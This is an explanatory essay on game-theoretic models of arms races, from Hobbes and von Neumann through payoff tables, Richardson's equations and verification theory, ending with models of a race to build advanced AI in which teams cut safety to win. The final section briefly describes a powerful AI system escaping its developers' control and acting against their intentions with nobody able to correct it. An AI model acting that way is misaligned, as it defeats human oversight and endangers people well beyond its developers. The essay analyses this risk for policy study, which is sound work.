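# Game-theoretic arguments for an AI arms race between states, and why dual-use technology gets exploited

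## The argument and the terms it uses

The exploitation argument holds that as long as no authority stands above states, some state will develop any technology with military potential in order to gain a military advantage, its rivals will have to follow, and this will continue unless war becomes obsolete. Thomas Hobbes set out the core of this reasoning in the seventeenth century, and nuclear weapons made it urgent in the 1950s. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) saw "little chance of a purely passive equilibrium" between the United States and the Soviet Union. Politicians and company executives now apply the argument to artificial intelligence (AI). They say that if one country slows down, a rival will not, so neither can safely do so.

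The result they expect is an arms race, a build-up in which each side arms faster because the other does. Much of the theory of arms races uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Von Neumann helped to found that field, but he made his case about technology in prose, without a single payoff table. Written out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

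1. No authority above states can enforce agreements between them or protect one from another.
2. War between states remains possible, and they plan for it.
3. Some technology gives the state that has it an edge in war.
4. A state without that technology, facing a rival that has it, risks defeat or has to give in to threats.
5. So some state will exploit the technology, and the others will follow.

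Scholars of international relations call the condition in the first line anarchy, meaning only that there is no enforcing authority. The term does not imply disorder, since trade, treaties and long periods of peace can all exist under anarchy.

The conclusion needs two assumptions beyond the four lines above it: that the weapon is worth its cost, and that waiting is unsafe. The first fails if the technology gives a real edge but costs more than the edge is worth. The second fails if each state can watch the other closely enough to start its own programme only after seeing the other start. Each assumption is plausible for some technologies and false for others.

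### Strong and weak versions

Near the end of *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann warns of forms of warfare worse than nuclear war, such as climate control, and writes that "once such possibilities become actual, they will be exploited." Read as a general law, this is the strong version of the claim that dual-use technology gets exploited. Several weaker claims are often called by the same name, and very different evidence would count against each.

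| Version | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| States exploit every technology with military potential | One technology with a clear military edge that all states left alone |
| States exploit most such technologies | A count in which they left half or more alone |
| At least one state will exploit it, whether or not others follow | A technology that no state took up, though at least one had the means |
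| At least the research will happen | A line of research that every capable state gave up, in secret as well as in public |

A single good counterexample refutes the strong version. The claim about "most" is hard to test because a count needs a full list of the technologies that states could have turned into weapons but did not, and abandoned ideas leave few records. The claim about "at least one state" can be true without an arms race, if other states don't respond. The claim about research is almost impossible to disprove, because research is easy to hide and, with a technology such as AI, civilian firms do much of it for their own reasons.

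"Exploit" is also ambiguous. Exploiting a technology means developing it for military advantage, which can mean researching it, fielding it (supplying it to the armed forces) or using it in war. Several states have researched, tested and fielded hydrogen bombs, but none has used one in war. Whether that counts as exploitation or restraint depends on which stage is meant, and a defender of the argument who switches between stages can never be proved wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in a 70th-anniversary essay on *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, observed that treaties have constrained biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, while nations have continued to build more weapons and new types of them. Both observations are compatible with the claim that states exploit most military technologies, but the first counts against the view that agreements under anarchy are worthless.

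### Where the argument comes from

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Strength alone therefore makes nobody safe. When two people want something that only one can have, each has reason to expect an attack. The most reasonable protection is what Hobbes called anticipation, which means mastering others by force or trickery until nobody dangerous is left. His argument works even if only a few people enjoy conquest, since those who would happily live "within modest bounds" cannot survive for long by defence alone. He listed three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory, of which distrust alone is enough for the exploitation argument.

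Agreements do not help much in this condition. Hobbes thought that people should give up some of their freedom to act when others will do the same, but that a person who does so alone only makes himself prey. In his view, promises hold only through "fear of some evil consequence upon the rupture", and a sovereign supplies that fear.

As proof that such a condition exists, Hobbes pointed to kings, who face one another in the "posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But he conceded that kings protect their subjects' industry in this way, so the misery of life without government does not follow for states. His starting point, that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, also fits states badly, because they differ enormously in strength and a small state cannot destroy a large one by surprise.

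Von Neumann thought nuclear weapons were taking that protection away. Existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Even a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He argued that for about 150 years, the tensions created by the industrial revolution could spread over more territory and larger political units, but that by 1955 the room for further expansion was running out.

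Von Neumann added to Hobbes an explanation of why nobody can simply ban the dangerous technology. The technologies he reviewed, including cheap nuclear energy, automation and climate control, were all useful, and all could be used for destruction. Technology with both civilian and military applications is now called dual-use. Von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was military secrecy. Officials who tried to separate classified science from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. That may be long enough for a secret, since even a short lead has value, but a ban has to last. Because anyone who breaks the ban can put the harmful technique to military use, the ban "puts a competitive premium on infringement". Only worldwide enforcement would work, but an authority strong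 enough to provide it could exist only if states had already settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary.

He was well placed to judge, as a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission whose computer had helped to build the hydrogen bomb, but he asserted most of this without counting cases. His remarks on secrecy show that knowledge leaks, but they don't show that every state will act on it. The climate example has never tested his prediction, because no state has acquired the global control of the climate that he expected within a few decades. He also warned that most first guesses about the political effects of new technology turn out to be wrong.

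On 9 July 1955, a month after von Neumann's essay appeared, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). Like von Neumann, they rejected the hope that war might go on with modern weapons prohibited. He had worried about cheating in peacetime, but they argued that once war broke out, both sides would start making hydrogen bombs whatever they had agreed before, because a side that made them would inevitably defeat a side that did not.

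If agreements fail only when war starts, they can work until then, and the signatories accepted this. They welcomed an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons as a first step, because it would reduce tension and, "if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely", ease the fear of a surprise attack. The argument also applies only to weapons that a country can build during a war, before either side wins. It is hard to reconcile with their other main point, that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, because a government that preferred defeat to universal death would have a reason not to build the bomb, even during a war.

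All of these writers started from what frightened people would decide. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), made the argument depend much less on anyone's reasoning. Waltz argued that states do well if they adopt the most effective military methods and suffer if they don't, so competition makes rivals resemble one another over time, whatever their leaders intended. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers copied its general staff, the body of officers that planned its wars. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz explained by their distance from the competition. This explanation is sensible, but it implies that the pressure varies and that a state under less of it has some choice. Waltz also noted that states, unlike firms, seldom disappear. If so, states become alike mostly by imitating one another, and governments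 can imitate badly, late or not at all.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe named a related idea military-economic adaptationism. It holds that economic and military competition keep technology and society developing together along fairly fixed paths. He offered it as a mechanism behind technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops with a momentum of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. The opposing school, constructivism, emphasizes the people and institutions that shape technology. Dafoe argued that each can be right within its own scope, and that the scale of analysis matters most. Competition may leave few options open across all the great powers over decades, but many inside one laboratory over two years. A particular AI company can therefore still decide what it builds and when, even if somebody in the world will build the technology.

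Historians have reason to be wary of explanations like these. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warned that military historians can assume determinism without stating it, and noted that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. A government that believes a weapon will be decisive has a motive to pursue it even if the belief is wrong, so a race can start over a technology that turns out to give no advantage.

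### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz (1950) described how this happens among groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group fears attack and acquires power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst. The cycle continues because no group ever feels entirely safe, so a state may arm even against a neighbour that wants only to be left alone.

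In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) asked when this pressure is strong and when it is weak. In his spiral model, states that seek only security provoke one another anyway. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* presents the model as key to explaining how states with fundamentally compatible goals can still end up at war.

Dual-use technology makes the problem worse, since a civilian programme can look from abroad like the early stage of a military one. The security dilemma accounts for only part of the exploitation argument, because it explains well why rivals follow but less well why anyone goes first. The motive for going first may be ambition, fear of a rival who has not moved yet, or commerce.

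### Two games

Game theorists reduce the situation to two states, A and B, each of which can restrain itself or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; higher is better. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither state would gain by changing only its own choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

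| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Talking does not change this, because a state does better by racing whether or not it believes its rival's promise to hold back.

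The result would change if some authority could take 3 points from any state that races. A would then get 2 from racing and 3 from restraint if its rival held back, and −2 from racing and 0 from restraint if its rival raced, so restraint would be the better choice in both cases. The argument assumes anarchy, meaning that no authority can impose such a penalty.

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In an arms race of this kind, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races.

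| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a restrained rival now brings 3, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so neither side gains by breaking mutual restraint. There are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and which one results depends on trust. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Restraint is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better only when 4p > p + 2, which means p must be above two-thirds. At 60 percent confidence A should race, even though it wants the same outcome as B and thinks B will probably cooperate.

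Such trust is easy to lose. A hunter who voices doubt about the others gives them a reason to doubt him, and so to leave first. Unlike the hunters, states must also worry that a rival that is content today may have a new government and new ambitions in ten years.

Jervis used the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation becomes more likely when being exploited does less harm (raising the 0 in the first table), exploiting the other side gains less (lowering the 5), mutual cooperation brings more benefit (raising the 3), mutual hostility does more harm (lowering the 1), and each side expects the other to cooperate. In a single round, changing the numbers doesn't affect A's best choice unless it changes their order. Cutting the 5 to 2 does this and turns the game into a stag hunt, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

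The strong version of the exploitation argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a race is possible, even likely where distrust is deep, but not inevitable. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a government would still prefer to continue if it knew for certain that its rival had stopped. The payoff tables take preferences as given, so they cannot show whether governments have this one, or how often states face each game.

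### What the premises leave open

The clause "unless war becomes obsolete" makes it sound as though there were one way out. The premises leave four.

War could become obsolete, meaning that states would neither fight one another nor plan for the possibility. The second condition is harder to meet. Hobbes compared war to bad weather, which is a tendency over many days rather than a shower or two, and by his standard a long peace between states that keep their guns trained on each other is still war. Von Neumann thought ending war was a much better solution than banning technology, but he did not trust such a peace to last. The revulsion at war that followed the First World War had failed to prevent another within twenty years, and people had believed several times before that war had become too destructive to fight. Whether the trend has changed since then is a statistical question.

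Anarchy could also end, or shrink, if states accepted an authority above them. The manifesto's signatories accepted that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". One of them, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, wanted to add that the limits must have everyone's agreement and serve everyone's interests. Von Neumann's objection applies here: states able to create such an authority would hardly need it.

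Some weapons are not worth having because they cost too much, work too unreliably, or harm the state that owns them. Von Neumann came close to making this point when he remarked that creating a new ice age "in order to annoy others" is not necessarily a rational programme. A technology whose effects also fall on its user lacks the advantage assumed in the argument, and rivals have less reason to follow a state that adopts it.

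Finally, states may be able to check and enforce restraint among themselves without a world government. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Hobbes thought every promise needs an "evil consequence" for breaking it, and the other party can supply one if it detects a breach early enough to respond and its response leaves the cheater no better off. In a stag hunt, verification only has to raise each side's confidence that the other will cooperate above a threshold, which is two-thirds with the numbers used here. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing what the rival is doing is useless unless cheating is penalized. Von Neumann would have replied that states cannot verify limits on a technology's military use if they cannot distinguish it from civilian use. The strength of that objection depends on how easily outsiders can make the distinction and how widely armies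 and industries have come to rely on the technology.

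## Game-theoretic models of why states arm

The payoff tables for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt describe governments that choose once, simultaneously, between two options. Real governments decide every year whether to arm and by how much, while watching one another. The best-known early model of an arms race accounts for how much states arm and for the fact that they watch one another, but it doesn't model governments as making choices.

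### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the model as a pair of equations for two countries, A and B:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The variables x and y are the arms levels of A and B, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change over time t. The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly A responds to B's arms and B to A's. The fatigue coefficients a and b measure how much the burden of each country's existing arms slows further growth. The constants g and h represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival.

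Suppose that k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, and that both countries start with nothing. Each arms at a rate of 10 a year at first. Once both have reached 5, the rate is 5 − 10 + 10, or 5. At 10 it is 10 − 20 + 10, or zero, and the build-up stops. Now suppose that k = l = 2 and a = b = 1.5, with the same grievances. The rate again starts at 10, but it rises to 15 when both countries have reached 10 and to 60 when they have reached 100, so the build-up never stops.

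If B adds one unit of arms and keeps it, A eventually adds k/a units in response, and B answers each of those with l/b units, for a total of kl/ab. In the first case that total is a quarter of a unit, and the responses die away. In the second it is about 1.8 units, and each round of responses is larger than the last. The race settles if ab is greater than kl and keeps escalating if ab is less than kl. Grievances affect the level at which a stable build-up stops, but settling every dispute would not make unstable reactions stable. With the second set of reactions, two unarmed countries with no grievances would start an escalating race as soon as one of them acquired a single weapon.

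A third country can destabilize a stable pair. Suppose that each of three countries reacts to each rival with a strength of 1 and has a fatigue coefficient of 1.5. Any two of them alone would reach stable levels of arms, since 1.5 × 1.5 is more than 1 × 1. But with all three armed at level x, each country's arms grow at a rate of 2x − 1.5x, or 0.5x, plus its grievance, so the buildup keeps accelerating.

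Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In them, each state reacts to the other by a fixed rule, without considering how its rival will respond to its next warship or whether the money would be better spent on something else. The model also contains no decision to go to war. Governments do sometimes follow reaction rules. Before 1914, for example, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. But a government can drop a rule when it sees where the rule is leading. The equations therefore show what would happen if reactions stayed the same, without explaining why they would.

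The statistical support is also thin. Richardson took the exponential growth in the two European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914 as evidence for his model, though he knew that arms races had not preceded other wars. Smith explains that spending can grow exponentially because of each country's own arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Most surveys of later work find only limited evidence of the stable reactions the model describes. India and Pakistan seemed to fit it well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The model is also loose enough that researchers can change the measure of arms, the period and the control variables until they find a fit.

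New technology causes a further difficulty. Smith cites an argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that some new military technologies bring increasing returns, so each addition to a large arsenal is worth more than the last. Several equilibria then become possible, and arms control might move states from a heavily armed one to a lightly armed one. A weaker state also has reason to switch to a different technology instead of copying the leader, which is not the response that the exploitation argument predicts.

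### When the dilemma repeats

Governments that do think ahead can weigh an immediate gain against their rival's later response. In the repeated version of the same prisoner's dilemma, states play repeatedly for the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, without knowing which round will be the last. A discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. It is lower if a government is impatient or expects to lose office, or if the rivalry may end.

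Suppose that each state holds back as long as the other does, and races for ever once it has seen the other race. A state that keeps to this gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to restraint is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So restraint can last in a prisoner's dilemma under anarchy, even between states that do not trust each other at all and would both cheat if they could get away with it. The threat of a future arms race deters them from cheating, as the threat of punishment by the sovereign does in Hobbes.

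The threat of punishment works only if the other side notices the cheating. If a state cheats undetected for three rounds, it collects 5 in each round before the punishment starts, and the condition for cooperation becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79. With n rounds of undetected cheating, the condition is δⁿ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds in which the cheater gains before punishment | Lowest discount factor that supports restraint |
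|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

A government with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep an agreement if it expected its cheating to be discovered within six rounds, and break it if it expected discovery to take seven, even with the same goodwill toward the other side. Detection therefore matters more than goodwill in this game. It is also easier to improve, because satellites can speed it up, while nothing can guarantee the next government's goodwill.

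Governments can lower the threshold in other ways. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treated the payoff structure as one explanation for cooperation without a central authority, and considered how states might change it. If cheating brought 4 instead of 5, the threshold would fall from one-half to one-third. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* recommends breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that a single breach gains little and each side can check the other's conduct before the next one.

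This result shows only that restraint is possible. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, since neither state gains by holding back alone. The punishment in the example is also severe, because one false alarm would end restraint permanently. A milder rule, under which both states race for two rounds and then return to restraint, would let restraint resume after a mistake, but it supports restraint only if δ is at least 0.62.

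The most serious difficulty arises when cheating can win the contest outright. Suppose one round of undetected racing has a probability w of giving the cheater a permanent lead worth 5 in every later round. The other state can then punish the cheater only if the gamble fails, and the condition for restraint becomes δ(1 − w) ≥ 0.5. If w is one-half or more, no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint. Repetition therefore helps least with technologies that give a large and lasting first-mover advantage, which are the ones that frighten governments most. Models of a race for advanced AI concentrate on this kind of advantage.

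### Mistrust between states that want the same thing

In the stag hunt, a state gains from restraint only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will also hold back. This is because it loses 2 points if it holds back and the rival arms (it gets 0 instead of 2), but only 1 point if it arms and the rival holds back (it gets 3 instead of 4).

More vulnerable states need more reassurance. If being caught unprepared were worth −7 to a state instead of 0, it would lose 9 by trusting wrongly, and it would need to be more than 90 percent confident that the other state would not arm. Jervis contrasted Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in weaker states' affairs before trouble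 reached it.

These differences allow mistrust to spread. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B's government would race whatever A did, a 25 percent chance that B is a vulnerable state that holds back only if it is more than 90 percent confident that A will too, and a 65 percent chance that B is an ordinary state with a threshold of two-thirds. B has the same beliefs about A. A vulnerable state can be at most 90 percent confident that the other will hold back, so it races. An ordinary state that understands this can be at most 65 percent confident, so it races too. A 10 percent chance of a committed racer therefore makes a race certain, although 90 percent of the possible governments would prefer mutual restraint.

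*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states whose inclinations to arm are private and vary continuously. It proves that, under the model's assumptions, even an arbitrarily small chance that one state will arm regardless can lead each to arm out of fear of the other, leaving a race as the only equilibrium. If that chance is small enough and the states can talk before they choose, there is also an equilibrium in which a race almost never happens, even though what they say doesn't bind them or directly change their payoffs.

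A state that plans to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival races, so it has an incentive to claim peaceful intentions, and the rival knows this. Talk can still help in some equilibria, but the model does not guarantee that states will reach them.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied riskier forms of reassurance, concessions that a trustworthy state is willing to make but an untrustworthy one would rather avoid. Suppose A is 60 percent confident that B is peaceful, and B makes a concession that all peaceful governments but only half of aggressive ones would make. By Bayes's rule, A's confidence should rise to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent, which is above the threshold. If all aggressive governments would make the concession too, A's confidence should stay at 60 percent.

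To reassure a rival, a government must also recognize that it might look threatening. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told the Senate in 1949 that any nation which thought the treaty founding NATO was directed against it should recall the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Jervis used this exchange to illustrate how a state that knows its own arms are defensive will take a rival's alarm as proof that the rival is aggressive. Two peaceful states that reason this way will each conclude that the other is a threat.

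This is the spiral account of arms races, and its remedy is reassurance. The deterrence account assumes that the rival does want to expand, so concessions encourage it and the danger lies in arming too little or too late. Jervis accepted that leaders can apply the spiral account to the wrong state. British leaders, partly because of how they understood the causes of the First World War, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy "helped destroy Europe". States can use game theory to find the best response to each kind of rival, but not to learn which kind they face. Both accounts can also fit the same behaviour, because a frightened state and an aggressive one may buy the same weapons.

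The deterrence account can also lead to a different game, chicken, in which a mutual race is the worst outcome for both sides. If one state is certain to race, the other does better to back down, so each tries to convince the other that it will not give way. In each of the two pure-strategy equilibria, one state races and the other yields. If a military technology threatened both sides with ruin, some state might still develop it, but its rival would not have to follow.

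### The price of an armed peace

In all these games a state either races or holds back, and holding back costs nothing. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) instead analysed states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms have no value in themselves, and a state cannot consume or invest what it spends on them. War is a costly lottery that eliminates the loser and frees the winner from having to arm again. Fearon worked out when peace can last and what it costs, given that each side can add only a limited quantity of arms before the other can react.

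In a simplified version with invented numbers, peace is worth 100 to each state, victory 160 after subtracting losses from the war, and defeat nothing. These values exclude the price of weapons. Attacking is then worth more than peace if the chance of winning is above 100/160, or 62.5 percent. The example also assumes that an attacker's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' weapons, and that a state can add 10 weapons before its rival notices.

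If both states are unarmed, the one that adds 10 weapons is certain to win. If each starts with 5, the attacker will have 15 of the 20 weapons and a 75 percent chance of winning, so it still gains by attacking. If each starts with 15, the attacker will have 25 of the 40 weapons and a 62.5 percent chance, which is exactly the point where it gains nothing by attacking. Each state must therefore keep at least 15 weapons that it never uses. If better surveillance cut the unseen addition from 10 weapons to 5, then 7.5 each would be enough. Detection matters here for a different reason than in the repeated game, because it reduces the number of weapons each state needs to keep the peace.

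This example is good support for the premise that a state is in danger if it lacks a weapon its rival has, but much weaker support for an arms race. Once each state has 15 weapons, neither has a reason to buy more, so the result is a steady burden. The example also depends on the value of conquest. If victory were worth less than 100, attacking even an unarmed neighbour would not be worthwhile, and neither state would need weapons. This is one way war could become obsolete even if anarchy persisted.

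New technology can restart the build-up by changing the odds that an attack succeeds. If an attacker's weapons counted for 1.2 times as much as a defender's, each state would need almost 26 weapons. If they counted for five-thirds as much, no number would be enough, because an attacker with equal forces would win 62.5 percent of the time even without secretly adding weapons.

In the abstract of *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis names two variables that decide how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether offence or defence is stronger, which political scientists call the offence-defence balance. The second is whether defensive postures look different from offensive ones. This differs from whether outsiders can tell military technology from civilian technology, since a border fort is plainly military but may threaten nobody. When defence is stronger and looks different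 from offence, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. The dilemma is worst when offence is stronger and the two look alike.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) extended Fearon's model to include wars as well as peace. In the extended model, states are best off when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter attack. As offence gains, keeping the peace requires more and more arms, until war replaces peace. Beyond that point, further gains for offence make states better off again, because wars become shorter and more decisive. States are worst off in the middle, where they bear heavy arms burdens and fight long wars. The paper's examples of a large offensive advantage include the unification of China under Qin Shi Huang, whose nine-year campaign of conquest ended more than two centuries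 of warring states.

Conquest is thus another way out of anarchy, but not one to recommend. Bressler and colleagues warn that governments have often overestimated the power of attack, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980. Their model also has only two states and assigns no value to the defeated side's future, so "better off" refers to the average outcome for winner and loser, calculated before either state knows which it will be.

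### Why inspection does not always solve the problem

Rivals rarely let each other's inspectors in, even though detection can hold off a race in one model and make peace cheaper in another. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard this as the real puzzle. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could in principle have agreed on the same political settlement without the expense. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state can remove that fear by opening its territory to inspection. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely do this because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attacker.

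In their model, state B might arm and state A might monitor it. If B stays closed, A has to rely on its own spies, satellites and intercepted communications. A deal on those terms is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − c.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value a deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict, and is the most A can offer B as a reward. G is B's gain from becoming newly armed rather than being caught and punished, and c is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain.

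Let δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and c = 0.2. If an attempt has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, A needs to detect at least 24 percent of unfinished attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, A needs to detect at least 48 percent. A weapon that states can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring. Dual-use technology instead lowers τ, because it makes it harder for A to tell compliance from cheating.

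B can raise τ by admitting inspectors, but this may also improve A's prospects in a war. Monitoring has to be close enough to deter B from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that A would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If A must detect 48 percent of attempts to cheat in order to deter B, but becomes dangerous to B once it can detect 40 percent, no level of inspection will work. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting the weapon. The obstacle is that A cannot make a binding promise to ignore what its inspectors learn, because under anarchy no higher authority can enforce it.

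"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In one of them, between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They made no such agreement on aircraft or armies. Factories for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers, and the inspections needed to rule this out would have exposed weaknesses that Britain was hiding, including dangerously low stocks of war material.

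Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but later talks on a similar limit succeeded once each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, without permission. Mobile missiles were harder to count from above. The United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. At one production site, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the others.

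Iraq is their most striking case and the most open to dispute. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear for the regime's survival. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, inspectors needed access to the palaces where he lived, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the US government was backing attempts to overthrow him. They conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and a US government that wanted Saddam gone may have had aims that no inspection could satisfy.

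The theory makes von Neumann's point about lions and lambs more precise. States need to detect violations early enough without exposing too many other secrets, but they don't need to separate every military use of a technology from every civilian one. Whether they can detect violations this way depends on the equipment, where it is, and what else is in the building. Better sensors can help, as can inspectors from a third party that both sides trust. States could also ban the civilian use. Coe and Vaynman point out in a footnote that the interwar powers might have verified a ban on all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up cars and lorries. Such a ban becomes less realistic the more widely an economy uses the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later examined how such differences between technologies affect agreements across many weapons.

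### What anarchy leaves undecided

No player in any of these models can appeal to a higher authority, yet the outcomes range from lasting restraint to war, so anarchy alone cannot explain an arms race. The outcome depends on how strongly states react, how soon they detect cheating, how much they lose by trusting the wrong rival, and whether a technology favours attack.

The models support some steps of the exploitation argument better than others. They assume that war is possible and that arms improve a state's chances in it, so they cannot count as evidence for either premise. Fearon's model gives a sound reason for the next premise, that falling behind is dangerous when a state can gain from conquest. The conclusion, that some state will exploit a technology and others will follow, holds only for some values of the payoffs and beliefs, and the case for it is strongest where a short period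 of secret work could bring a permanent lead. Most of the models deal with how many weapons of a known kind states build, and are of little help in predicting whether a government will develop a new kind whose military value nobody yet knows.

Officials may not consider every possible outcome in a model. In 1903, a British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It favoured building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

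## Game-theoretic models of a race for advanced AI

The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up stronger than its rival, but models of a race for advanced AI add the possibility that winning is a disaster for the winner too. The first state to build a very capable system may lose control of it, meaning that the system acts against its developers' intentions and nobody can correct it. Safety work takes time, so rushing makes loss of control more likely, and the damage would extend beyond the winner's borders. Each state therefore has to weigh its own losses from coming second against the harm that rushing might do to everyone.

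Most of the models concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most or all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far outperform them.

### Skimping on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

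A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's system works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, teams tend to differ so much in capability that cutting safety seldom changes who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its system is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

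s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway and has less to lose by gambling. With more enmity, each has more to gain.

The model has two other versions, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. With µ set at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
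|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when the race is close and cut safety in response. Teams that don't know where they stand can't do this. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team goes only fast enough to make overtaking unattractive, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With enmity at 1, a team that leads by 0.1 keeps its safety at 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster.

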